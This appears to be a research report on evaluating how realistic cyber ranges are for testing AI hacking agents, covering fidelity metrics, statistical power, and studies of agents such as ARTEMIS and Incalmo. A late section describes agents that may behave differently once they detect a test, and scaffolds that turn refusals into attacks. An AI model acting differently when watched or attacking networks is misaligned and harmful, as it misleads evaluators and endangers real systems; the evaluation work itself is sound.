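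Two directory graphs have different nodes, so builders have to compare properties such as the smallest cut or the number of sessions per user. *Modeling framework unifying contact and social networks* (2023) calculates a distance between 0 and 1 for each property of an artificial network and combines these distances into a global score. The formula may matter less than the choice of properties. *Generating fine-grained surrogate temporal networks* (2022) compared artificial networks with real ones using four distances. The distances varied in size, but the ranking of the methods stayed stable. By contrast, ADSynth looks realistic or unrealistic depending on the property, since it matched a real university's maximum number of sessions per user but not the typical number.

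### Can anyone tell the range from a real network?

Evaluators can also avoid choosing a formula for each property by running an indistinguishability test. They mix data from the range with data from real firms and have an expert or a program sort it by source.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the version of the test that uses a program. The evaluators label each item "range" or "real", shuffle the items, train a classifier on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of each kind, an accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. The study of wear and tear on malware sandboxes amounted to such a test, and the sandboxes failed it because the classifier told them from real machines with 93% accuracy.

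The result is easy to understand, and builders can see what to fix from the features the classifier relies on. The classifier can also be simple. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a neural network with 20 hidden units on papers from a machine learning conference. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, it detected the difference between subject areas essentially every time.

A range of 24 machines is harder to test. Suppose the evaluators train a classifier on half of the range's machines and an equal number of real ones, which leaves 24 machines for the test. A classifier that guesses gets 17 or more right about 3% of the time, so 17 is a sensible threshold for declaring a difference. But a classifier that can tell the machines apart 65% of the time reaches 17 only about 36% of the time, so the range would usually pass a test it should fail. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers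 these tests unsuitable for small data sets, because the evaluators must use some of the data for training.

Evaluators can get more data by classifying log entries instead of machines. They should then test the classifier on machines left out of training, or it may learn to recognize each machine from its other entries. Because real firms differ from one another, evaluators also need to know how easily a classifier can tell them apart. If it can tell one volunteer firm from the other nine 90% of the time, then 90% accuracy for the range means the range is no easier to distinguish than that firm.

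Experts notice different things than a classifier given login times does. An accountant, for example, will know that payroll clerks are busy at the end of the month. An expert who sorts 24 log excerpts must also get at least 17 right before anyone should conclude that the range is recognizable, because the arithmetic is the same.

If a classifier cannot tell a range's data from real data, that shows only that it found no difference in the chosen features. *TrafficGPT* (2024), for example, trains a classifier to tell real traffic flows from generated ones. A range could pass that test with empty mailboxes and a directory that no administrator would set up, since neither appears in the traffic. The test also uses recorded data, whereas an agent interacting with the network can message an employee and notice that nobody replies.

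Failing the test can be equally misleading, because the cause may be trivial. If every machine name in the range begins with "RANGE", the classifier will be right every time, even though the builders can fix the names in an afternoon. They should remove such giveaways, especially since an agent could also use them to recognize the range, and then rerun the test to find out what else differs.

### How weights decide a single score

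A buyer or regulator choosing between ranges might still prefer one number. The usual method is to score each dimension from 0 to 1, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. For example, if range A scores 0.9 for software versions and 0.2 for user activity, and range B scores 0.5 for both, then weights of 0.5 on each dimension give A a total of 0.55 and B a total of 0.5.

| Weights (software, user activity) | Range A | Range B |
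|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Range A scores higher whenever software has more than 43% of the weight. The right weight depends on the agent rather than on the ranges. Software matters more for an agent that relies on known exploits, and user activity matters more for one that takes over logged-in sessions. The ranking is the same for all weights only if one range is at least as good as the other on every dimension.

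Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation*, tried to choose weights systematically using the analytic hierarchy process. Judges compare criteria in pairs and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method then finds the weights whose ratios best fit these ratings and checks the ratings for contradictions. For example, if judges rate realism twice as important as isolation, and isolation three times as important as usability, they should rate realism about six times as important as usability.

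Kampourakis and colleagues used ChatGPT 5 in place of human judges, asking it to play four experts: a range architect, an industrial security engineer, a training coordinator and an operations manager. Among ten criteria for ranges that represent critical infrastructure, realism received a weight of 0.317, security and isolation 0.254, and training effectiveness 0.130. The other seven, including cost and vendor support, shared the remaining 0.299.

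They then scored two published ranges from 1 to 5 on each criterion. PowerCyber, an electricity-grid testbed with real industrial hardware, got 3.28 overall, and ENIGMA, which simulates a vehicle's internal network, got 2.65. PowerCyber's overall score should be 3.09 based on the printed weights and scores, but this error doesn't change the ranking. With equal weights, ENIGMA ranks higher, averaging 2.9 to PowerCyber's 2.4.

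The scores are as unreliable as the weights. Kampourakis and colleagues gave ENIGMA the lowest mark for isolation because they found no mention of it. If ENIGMA turned out to have the same basic isolation as PowerCyber, its total would rise to 3.16, above PowerCyber's recalculated 3.09. Kampourakis and colleagues also found nothing about maintenance for either range, but gave one a 1 and the other a 2.

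The check for contradictions can't detect any of this. The answers passed, with a ratio of 0.069 against a limit of 0.10, but that shows only that the imaginary experts didn't contradict themselves. Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that other expert roles would shift the weights, call their own weights illustrative until real experts confirm them, and advise evaluators to vary them. The score is also a problem for agent evaluations because more than two-thirds of the total has nothing to do with realism, so a range could raise its score with a better web interface.

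In the master's thesis *Towards a Capability Maturity Model for a Cyber Range* (Rhodes University), Aschmann (2020) proposes rating a range from I to V on both capability, meaning what it can do, and maturity, which covers its staff, processes and technology. A range might be at level II for capability and level IV for maturity. With separate ratings, a strong organization can't make up for a weak range, as it could in a single combined score.

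Fourteen experts, five from the same organization, reviewed the proposal. They rejected the numbers of hosts, addresses and services as the deciding metrics and put more emphasis on the content of the range and the fidelity of its machines. That is sensible, but Aschmann did not define metrics for the levels, so two assessors could rate the same range differently. Also, maturity describes the facility, which can be well run and still host an unrealistic network.

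### Difficulty scores measure something else

A range may also have a difficulty score. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, presents one scoring system. The system rates each step of an attack on five capabilities, such as reconnaissance, finding flaws and staying hidden, and adds a rating for planning the whole operation. Totals usually fall between 0 and 10. A newcomer to security research could handle a scenario that scores below 4, while one above 9 requires top skills.

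Hard steps dominate the total. For n steps with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)) + planning/5.

Ten steps that score 3.0 each come to 5.3 before planning is added, so even a long chain of easy steps stays in the medium band. Irregular's worked example imitates the Russian hacking group APT29 in ten steps. Its hardest step scores 3.4, planning scores 4.2, and the total is 5.4.

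None of this measures resemblance to a real firm. On Irregular's scale for the breadth of reconnaissance, a task scores 0 if the evaluators give the agent the exact address and service to attack, whatever the network looks like. The scale also refers to human difficulty, but an agent may find some steps, such as reading thousands of files, much easier than a person would.

Irregular calls the total "coarse by design" and publishes the score of each step beside it, because two scenarios can reach the same total in very different ways. This is also a good reason to publish fidelity as a profile.

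### Several ranges weighted by type of firm

Suppose evaluators have built a range for each of three types of firm. To estimate a success rate, they can weight each range's result by how common that type of firm is, so they don't have to invent the weights.

| Type of firm | Share of firms | Agent's success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: second login factor, prompt patches | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
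| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Neglected: old software, reused passwords | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| All | 1.0 | – | 0.49 |

An evaluator who tested only the neglected range would report 0.9, almost twice the estimate for all firms. These weights describe the population, so a survey can show that they are wrong, which is not possible for a weight of 0.317 on realism.

The shares have to be fairly accurate. If 30% of firms were strict and 20% neglected, the estimate would drop from 0.49 to 0.41, a change of eight points when the claim about the example range allows an error of ten. Surveys are of limited help because they usually report one practice at a time. In DSIT's survey, 47% of British businesses required two-factor authentication and 73% restricted administrator rights, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 20% to 47%. To define types by combinations of practices, the builders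 need each firm's answers.

The estimate's precision also depends on how many runs each range gets. With ten runs in each of the three ranges, the standard error is 8.5 points. Most of it comes from the ordinary firms, because they are the most common type and their success rate is closest to one half. Splitting the same 30 runs 5, 18 and 7, with 18 in the ordinary firms' range, cuts the standard error to 7.2 points. The standard error doesn't cover differences between firms of the same type, since one range stands for every ordinary firm.

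### A fidelity statement to publish with the results

Published descriptions of ranges seldom let readers judge their fidelity. *BlueSTAR*, whose AI defenders work in two ranges, does better than most because it includes a paragraph on fidelity and a table of each range's subnets and hosts. Both ranges have a misconfigured certificate service that attackers can exploit, and the paper supports this choice by citing SpecterOps, which says most real deployments of that service have the same flaw. Some variants of the ranges should lack the flaw, since not every real deployment has it. For the layout and the mix of hosts, the paper cites standard architecture patterns instead of data from real firms.

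A fidelity statement of about one page could give readers what they need. The one below describes the example range before its builders correct the gaps they have found. All its figures are invented, and most come from earlier examples.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's success rate in the range is within ten points of its rate at the firms represented |
| Firms represented | Private UK firms with 50 to 249 staff, their own directory service and nobody watching the alerts |
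| Baseline | Ten volunteer firms; for files and weaknesses, only one of them, with 240 machines |
| Test conditions | Start with one employee's login; at most 100 million tokens; success means control of the directory domain |
| Left out | Cloud directory; employees who answer messages |
| Indistinguishability test | A classifier labeled 19 of 24 machines correctly, mainly from login times |
| Result | 6 of 10 runs succeeded with the planted weaknesses and 1 of 10 without them |
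| Estimate for the firms | 25%, since 3 of the 10 firms have a comparable route; standard error about 11 points, from the few runs and few firms |
| Verdict on the claim | Not supported yet: the error is too large, and the files make the range too easy |

The profile goes underneath, with the likely direction of each mismatch.

| Dimension | Range | Baseline | Likely effect of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
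| Topology scale | 18 workstations | 50 to 249 | Unclear: less to search, but fewer mistakes to find |
| Software versions | All workstations on version A | 60% A, 30% B, 10% C (distance 0.40; random draw 0.12) | Depends on the agent's exploits |
| Identities and permissions | 1 of 60 accounts has a mapped path to domain control, and the agent starts there | Not measured | Probably easier |
| Files and credentials | 4 documents per machine; 6.25% hold a working password | 500 documents; 0.02% | Easier |
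| Weaknesses | Testers found 50 per 100 hosts | 45 per 100 hosts | Easier for agents that search files, harder for those that analyze permissions |
| User activity | No new program names in the second week | 40 new names | The agent may recognize the simulation |
| Change over time | No accounts of former employees | 5 at a firm with 50 staff | Harder |
| Defensive tooling | Endpoint protection on every machine | 90% of machines | Harder |

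## Testing which dimensions change an agent's results

The fidelity profile of the example range lists guesses at the likely effect of each mismatch. Evaluators can check these guesses with sensitivity tests, in which they change one dimension of the range, run the agent again and compare the success rates. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, tools, prompt, token limit and starting login. Evaluators should also interleave runs on the original and changed ranges, so that a fault at the model's provider doesn't affect only one of them.

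### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the agent takes control of the domain in 60% of runs when each machine has 4 documents, and the builders suspect that 500 documents would lower the rate to 30%. Each run gives only a success or a failure, so they need many of them. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of runs per condition is then

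n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average. For 60% and 30%, n is 42. Smaller effects take many more runs. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes 97 runs per condition, and a fall to 50% takes 388. The claim about the example range allows an error of ten points, so an effect that could break the claim by itself may be too expensive to detect.

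Published comparisons often use far fewer runs. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares two versions of an agent on a cyber range challenge, one guided by a strategic summary written by an algorithm and the other by a summary written by a language model. The first succeeded in 3 of 15 runs and the second in 6 of 14, and the paper concludes that the language model's summaries are better. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Detecting a real difference between success rates of 20% and 43% would take about 64 runs of each version.

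### Changing five dimensions at once

The builders might want to test five mismatches from the profile: documents per machine, operating system versions, former employees' accounts, variety of user activity, and number of workstations. Each has two settings, the range's current value and the volunteer firms' value.

Changing one dimension at a time requires the original network and five altered ones, with 42 runs on each. Another method is to give each of the five dimensions two settings, build all 32 combinations, and run the agent three times on each. Half of those 96 runs have 4 documents per machine and half have 500. Within each half, the other four dimensions take each setting equally often, so their effects cancel out when the halves are compared. The same comparison works for each dimension, so every run provides evidence about all five.

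The table prices both designs at $168 and 15.4 hours a run, GPT-6.2 Astra's medians on Zero Energy.

| Design | Networks | Runs | Cost | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension at a time | 6 | 252 | $42,336 | 162 days |
| All combinations | 32 | 96 | $16,128 | 62 days |

Running several copies of the range in parallel would shorten the wait. The actual cost could be higher, since a median does not reflect how expensive the longest runs are. Building 32 networks also takes work, but a well-chosen set of 16, with six runs each, keeps the design balanced.

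Five tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the level to 1% for each test brings that chance below 5%, but raises the total number of runs to 378 for the first design and 128 for the second.

### When dimensions interact

The smaller design relies on the dimensions acting independently, meaning that changing one has the same effect whatever the settings of the others. Suppose the builders replace one of the five dimensions with a responder who acts on alerts. Without the responder, extra documents cut the agent's success rate from 60% to 30%. With the responder, the agent succeeds in 5% of runs either way. Averaged over both settings, the documents lower the success rate from 32.5% to 17.5%. A test with 96 runs would detect that difference only about 40% of the time. To detect it reliably, the builders would need about 260 runs, slightly more than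 the 252 they were trying to avoid.

Interactions can also mislead evaluators who change one dimension at a time. An agent might get in through either a password in a file or outdated software. If the builders remove only the passwords or only the old software, the agent takes the other route and still succeeds in 60% of runs. If they remove both, it succeeds in 10%. Testing only single changes would suggest that neither dimension matters, but the balanced design would show the average success rate falling from 60% to 35% when either one is removed.

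With 96 runs, evaluators can detect only very strong interactions. Any two dimensions divide the runs into four groups of 24, so the estimated interaction between them has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A sensible plan is to run the balanced design first, then add runs for any pair of dimensions that seems to interact.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so neither design could have shown whether making the network easier would help the model. Evaluators could choose a weaker model that succeeds about half the time, but the dimensions that hinder a weak model may not hinder a strong one.

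### ARTEMIS on a live university network

Tests on live networks can't change one dimension at a time, but they show how agents perform when every dimension is real. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Most ran Unix-like systems, but there were also connected devices and a few Windows machines. The university required monthly vulnerability scans, a firewall on each machine, prompt patching, and stricter controls on riskier systems.

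The researchers gave each of ten security professionals $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with Kali Linux, and asked them to work at least ten hours. The AI agents used the same kind of machine. One was the researchers' own ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model starts sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task, and a separate module checks findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

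They scored each valid finding by adding points for technical difficulty to points for severity, which ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. Participants got fewer points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
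| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It also came second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone, so the choice of weights hardly affects its placing. It was less accurate than most of the professionals, though, with 2 of its 11 submissions invalid.

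Some weaknesses were easier for people to exploit and others for agents. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS, which works through a command line, overlooked that flaw and reported minor ones in the same product. Six professionals found a flaw in a modern server-management page, but none found the same flaw on an older server because their browsers refused its outdated encryption. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited the older server with a command-line tool that connected anyway. A range without obsolete equipment would lack such targets, and a human tester might not notice their absence.

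Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It made one attempt at each flaw with each of five levels of hints, and found the right flaw in 8 of the 20 attempts. It found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to examine. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS struggles to recognize promising patterns rather than to carry out the technical steps. That seems plausible, but single attempts are noisy. According to their table, ARTEMIS found the remote-control flaw with the least help and missed it with the most, although they write that it succeeded with the most detailed hints.

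The defenses were not fully real, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would otherwise have blocked. Each agent configuration also produced only one scored result, and the researchers say their samples were too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests. They suggest building runnable replicas of such environments. Running the same agents on a replica and on the live network would give range builders a direct test of absolute validity.

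### Incalmo and MHBench

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The researchers designed ten by hand, including a copy of the network that attackers breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. They generated the other 30 with a program. It creates two to four subnets of 7 to 15 machines each, connects them at random, and marks 30% of the machines behind the outer subnet as targets. It then plants a route to each target and checks that the route works.

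In the Incalmo system, the language model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, instead of writing shell commands. Conventional programs carry out the tasks, and other programs keep a record of the network and suggest attack paths. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. When the same model wrote its own commands, using a prompt prepared with an expert, it succeeded on 3.

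Success meant capturing at least one target in at least one of five trials. This is a generous standard, since an agent that succeeded in 20% of trials would pass on about 67% of networks (1 − 0.8^5). Incalmo did much better than that on 28 networks, where it captured at least one target in all five trials, but it captured every target on only nine.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of Incalmo on ten of the networks. With Incalmo intact, ten language models each succeeded on six to nine of the networks. Without the high-level tasks, no model succeeded on any. Without access to the network record and path suggestions, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. These controlled comparisons changed the attacker rather than the range.

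Differences between the 40 networks give some clues about how layout affects an agent's results. Incalmo's three failures were all on networks where it had to scan from outside and again from inside, and the models didn't seem to account for the two scans giving different results. But these networks also differ in other ways. MHBench has two 25-machine networks with the same layout and goal, but only one requires the agent to gain higher privileges before it can read the data. Comparing this pair comes closer to a sensitivity test. More such pairs would make the benchmark more useful to range builders.

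Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo on the university network as well, and it found nothing. They attribute this to its rigid sequence of tasks, which left it stuck in early reconnaissance. This is the clearest case of an agent doing well in emulated networks and failing on a live one, but several things changed at once. The live network was at least 160 times larger, no builder had planted attack paths in it, and Lin and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of Claude Sonnet 4. Incalmo also tries every possible attack path, which its designers found fast enough for networks of hundreds of machines. Running it on MHBench networks with thousands of extra machines would show whether size alone makes it fail.

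### Agents trained in simulators

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning have studied the gap between artificial and real networks for longer. Training takes so many attempts that they usually do it in a simulator and then move the trained agent, or policy, to a network with real software. Nack and Bastian (2024), in *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques*, describe how roboticists prepare for a similar move by randomly varying the simulated surroundings, so that the policy doesn't depend on one version of them. Nack and Bastian called this approach largely unexplored in cybersecurity.

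Measurements are still scarce. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* notes that most work with cyber defense simulators stays in simulation. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) models an emulated network but tests its agents only in simulation, because a proper test in the emulated network would be a major project "without much precedent".

The most quoted result comes from CybORG, a simulator with a matching emulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reports that policies trained in the simulator succeeded in only 66% of attempts in the emulator. Measuring the loss also requires the policies' success rate in the simulator. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) gives success rates before and after transfer for attackers moved between platforms without retraining. Their success rate fell from 60.5% on the platform where they had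 trained to 45.2% after the move, a loss of about a quarter. It did not fall when the platforms were closely matched.

Saika and colleagues also ran transferred policies on emulated machines, where the policies behaved much like those native to the platform. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups' behavior was 0.085, where 0 means identical behavior. This similarity is weaker evidence than a success rate, because two policies can behave similarly and still differ in how often they win.

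A successful transfer can also depend on patterns the two networks share. *NASimEmu* (2023) moved a simulator-trained attacker to an emulated network of ten virtual machines, where it broke into machines and got past firewalls. The agent could tell which subnet probably held ordinary users and nothing sensitive, because it had trained on other networks built from the same scenario. A real firm's network wouldn't follow that scenario. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents may do very well in a simulator by exploiting its artifacts and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. Language models could have the same problem if developers train them on ranges similar to those that evaluators use.

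Two groups have tried to avoid the gap. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) generates its simulator from recordings of an emulated network, so that agents practice the same actions they will later use. Du and Kiekintveld train a defender directly on eight emulated machines. They argue that simulators leave out login delays, actions that partly fail, dependencies between services, and users' traffic. Their network includes users simulated by GHOSTS, and an administrator's routine check looks just like an attacker's scan. But their ablations remove only parts of the defender, so they don't show how much the simulated users matter.

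Transfer studies compare whole environments, so they show that fidelity matters for these agents but not which dimension is responsible. Most also go no further than emulated networks, where range builders' difficulties begin.

### The scaffold can matter more than the range

A model's scaffold is the software around it, including the harness that runs its commands and any prompts, memory and sub-agents. In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published a ranking of nine American and nine Chinese models. *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each model issued commands one at a time, with no supporting software. Half of the score was for finding flaws in compiled programs and half for progress through a defended Active Directory network. Only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Booz Allen then gave an attack harness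 to a model that had ranked 15th, and that model matched Mythos.

The results on MHBench support the same conclusion. Changing the scaffold raised the number of networks where the same model succeeded from 3 to 37, whereas the extra machines in Jiang and colleagues' ranges lowered each model's score by about ten percentage points. An evaluator who upgrades the scaffold while making the range more realistic could see scores rise and wrongly conclude that realism makes no difference.

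The effect of a scaffold also depends on the environment. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. The difference is probably one challenge, and Lin and colleagues attribute it to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Part of that gap comes from running time, since CyAgent stopped in under two hours and ARTEMIS ran for ten. Still, a system for managing long tasks helps little with short ones. An evaluator who uses only a simple scaffold to test whether a larger network changes the results may get an answer that doesn't apply to an attacker with a better scaffold.

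Evaluators should therefore repeat any important sensitivity test with a second scaffold. If adding documents lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points with a basic scaffold but by 5 with one that indexes files, the drop depends on the scaffold as much as on the documents.

### Whether the agent takes the range for a test

An agent that concludes it is in a test may behave differently from one that believes the network is real. It might attack more noisily because it thinks nobody will be harmed, look for a flaw it assumes the builders planted, or agree to a task it would otherwise refuse. These effects could raise or lower its score, and there is little direct evidence of their size in cyber ranges.

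Refusals are the closest evidence on whether signs of a test change an agent's results. On the university network, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task, and so did another agent, MAPTA, with GPT-5. Neither model refused when it ran inside ARTEMIS, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the scaffold and prompts made the difference. If those can change whether a model attacks at all, clues in the network that suggest a test might do so too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also reports that its agents retrieved published solutions, which is possible only if the agent or a search engine connects the environment with a known exercise.

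Builders can measure how easy it is to tell their range from a real network. Du and Kiekintveld's scripted attackers use three checks to detect decoys: whether a service identifies itself as a genuine one would, whether a discovered password works on the service it belongs to, and whether a captured machine shows the usual signs of production use. The builders of the example range could run the same checks on every machine in the range and at a volunteer firm, then compare the share of machines that look suspicious in each.

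Evaluators can then treat clues that the range is a test as another dimension. One version of the range would have obvious clues, such as machine names beginning with "RANGE", and another would have ordinary names, with the same weaknesses, files and prompt in both. Evaluators should record refusals and failed logins as well as successes, and search the transcripts for remarks about being tested. An agent may notice the test without saying so, so comparing its behavior across the two versions is more informative than the remarks. Evaluators should count refusals as a separate outcome, because excluding them hides one of the effects that the comparison is meant to find.

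### A provisional ranking of the evidence

The table ranks the eight dimensions by the strength of the published evidence that they change an attacking agent's results. That evidence comes from controlled comparisons, which vary one dimension and little else; comparisons across ranges or machines, which also differ in other ways; and opinions based on experience or on reading failed runs.

| Rank | Dimension | Grade | Best evidence |
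|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Topology scale | Controlled comparison | Jiang and colleagues added background machines to the same attack paths, and all four models lost about ten points |
| 2 | Defensive tooling | Controlled comparison, mostly single runs | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* added AI defenders to the same networks |
| 3 | Weaknesses | Comparison across ranges | GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, which has no planted route |
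| 4 | Software versions | Comparison across machines, one case | ARTEMIS exploited an old server that defeated people's browsers |
| 5 | Files and credentials | Opinion from failed runs | Liu and colleagues saw agents capture a wiki without searching it properly |
| 6 | Identities and permissions | Opinion | SpecterOps says that small directories favor models' short-term memory |
| 7 | User activity | Opinion | Du and Kiekintveld say that missing user traffic weakens trained defenders |
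| 8 | Change over time | Opinion | Liu and colleagues restart some machines to test whether agents can keep their access |

On weaknesses, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 detected 35% of web application flaws two interactions from the starting page, but 11% of those six interactions away. Deeper flaws may be harder to detect for other reasons, so this is also a comparison across cases, not a controlled experiment. On user activity, Mahoney and Chan ran a controlled experiment with real traffic, but it tested intrusion detectors, not agents.

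Only the first two dimensions appear to have been tested in published experiments where an agent attacked and little else changed, and those experiments cover only part of each dimension. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of background machines but not the barriers between segments. The defender experiments added a responder with advance warning but did not, for example, change the share of machines with endpoint protection. No experiment seems to have varied any of the other six dimensions alone: weaknesses, software versions, files and credentials, identities and permissions, user activity, or change over time.

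A low rank means that nobody has tested the dimension, so it could still have the largest effect. For the example range, the builders should start with files and credentials, where the gap is widest and the change is easy to make. The comparison needs 84 runs, 42 per condition, which would cost about $14,100 at Zero Energy's median cost per run. If the success rate falls by 30 percentage points or more, they have found a mismatch at least three times as large as their claim allows. If it hardly changes, they can't yet conclude that the gap is harmless, because a test of this size would miss a ten-point fall more often than not.
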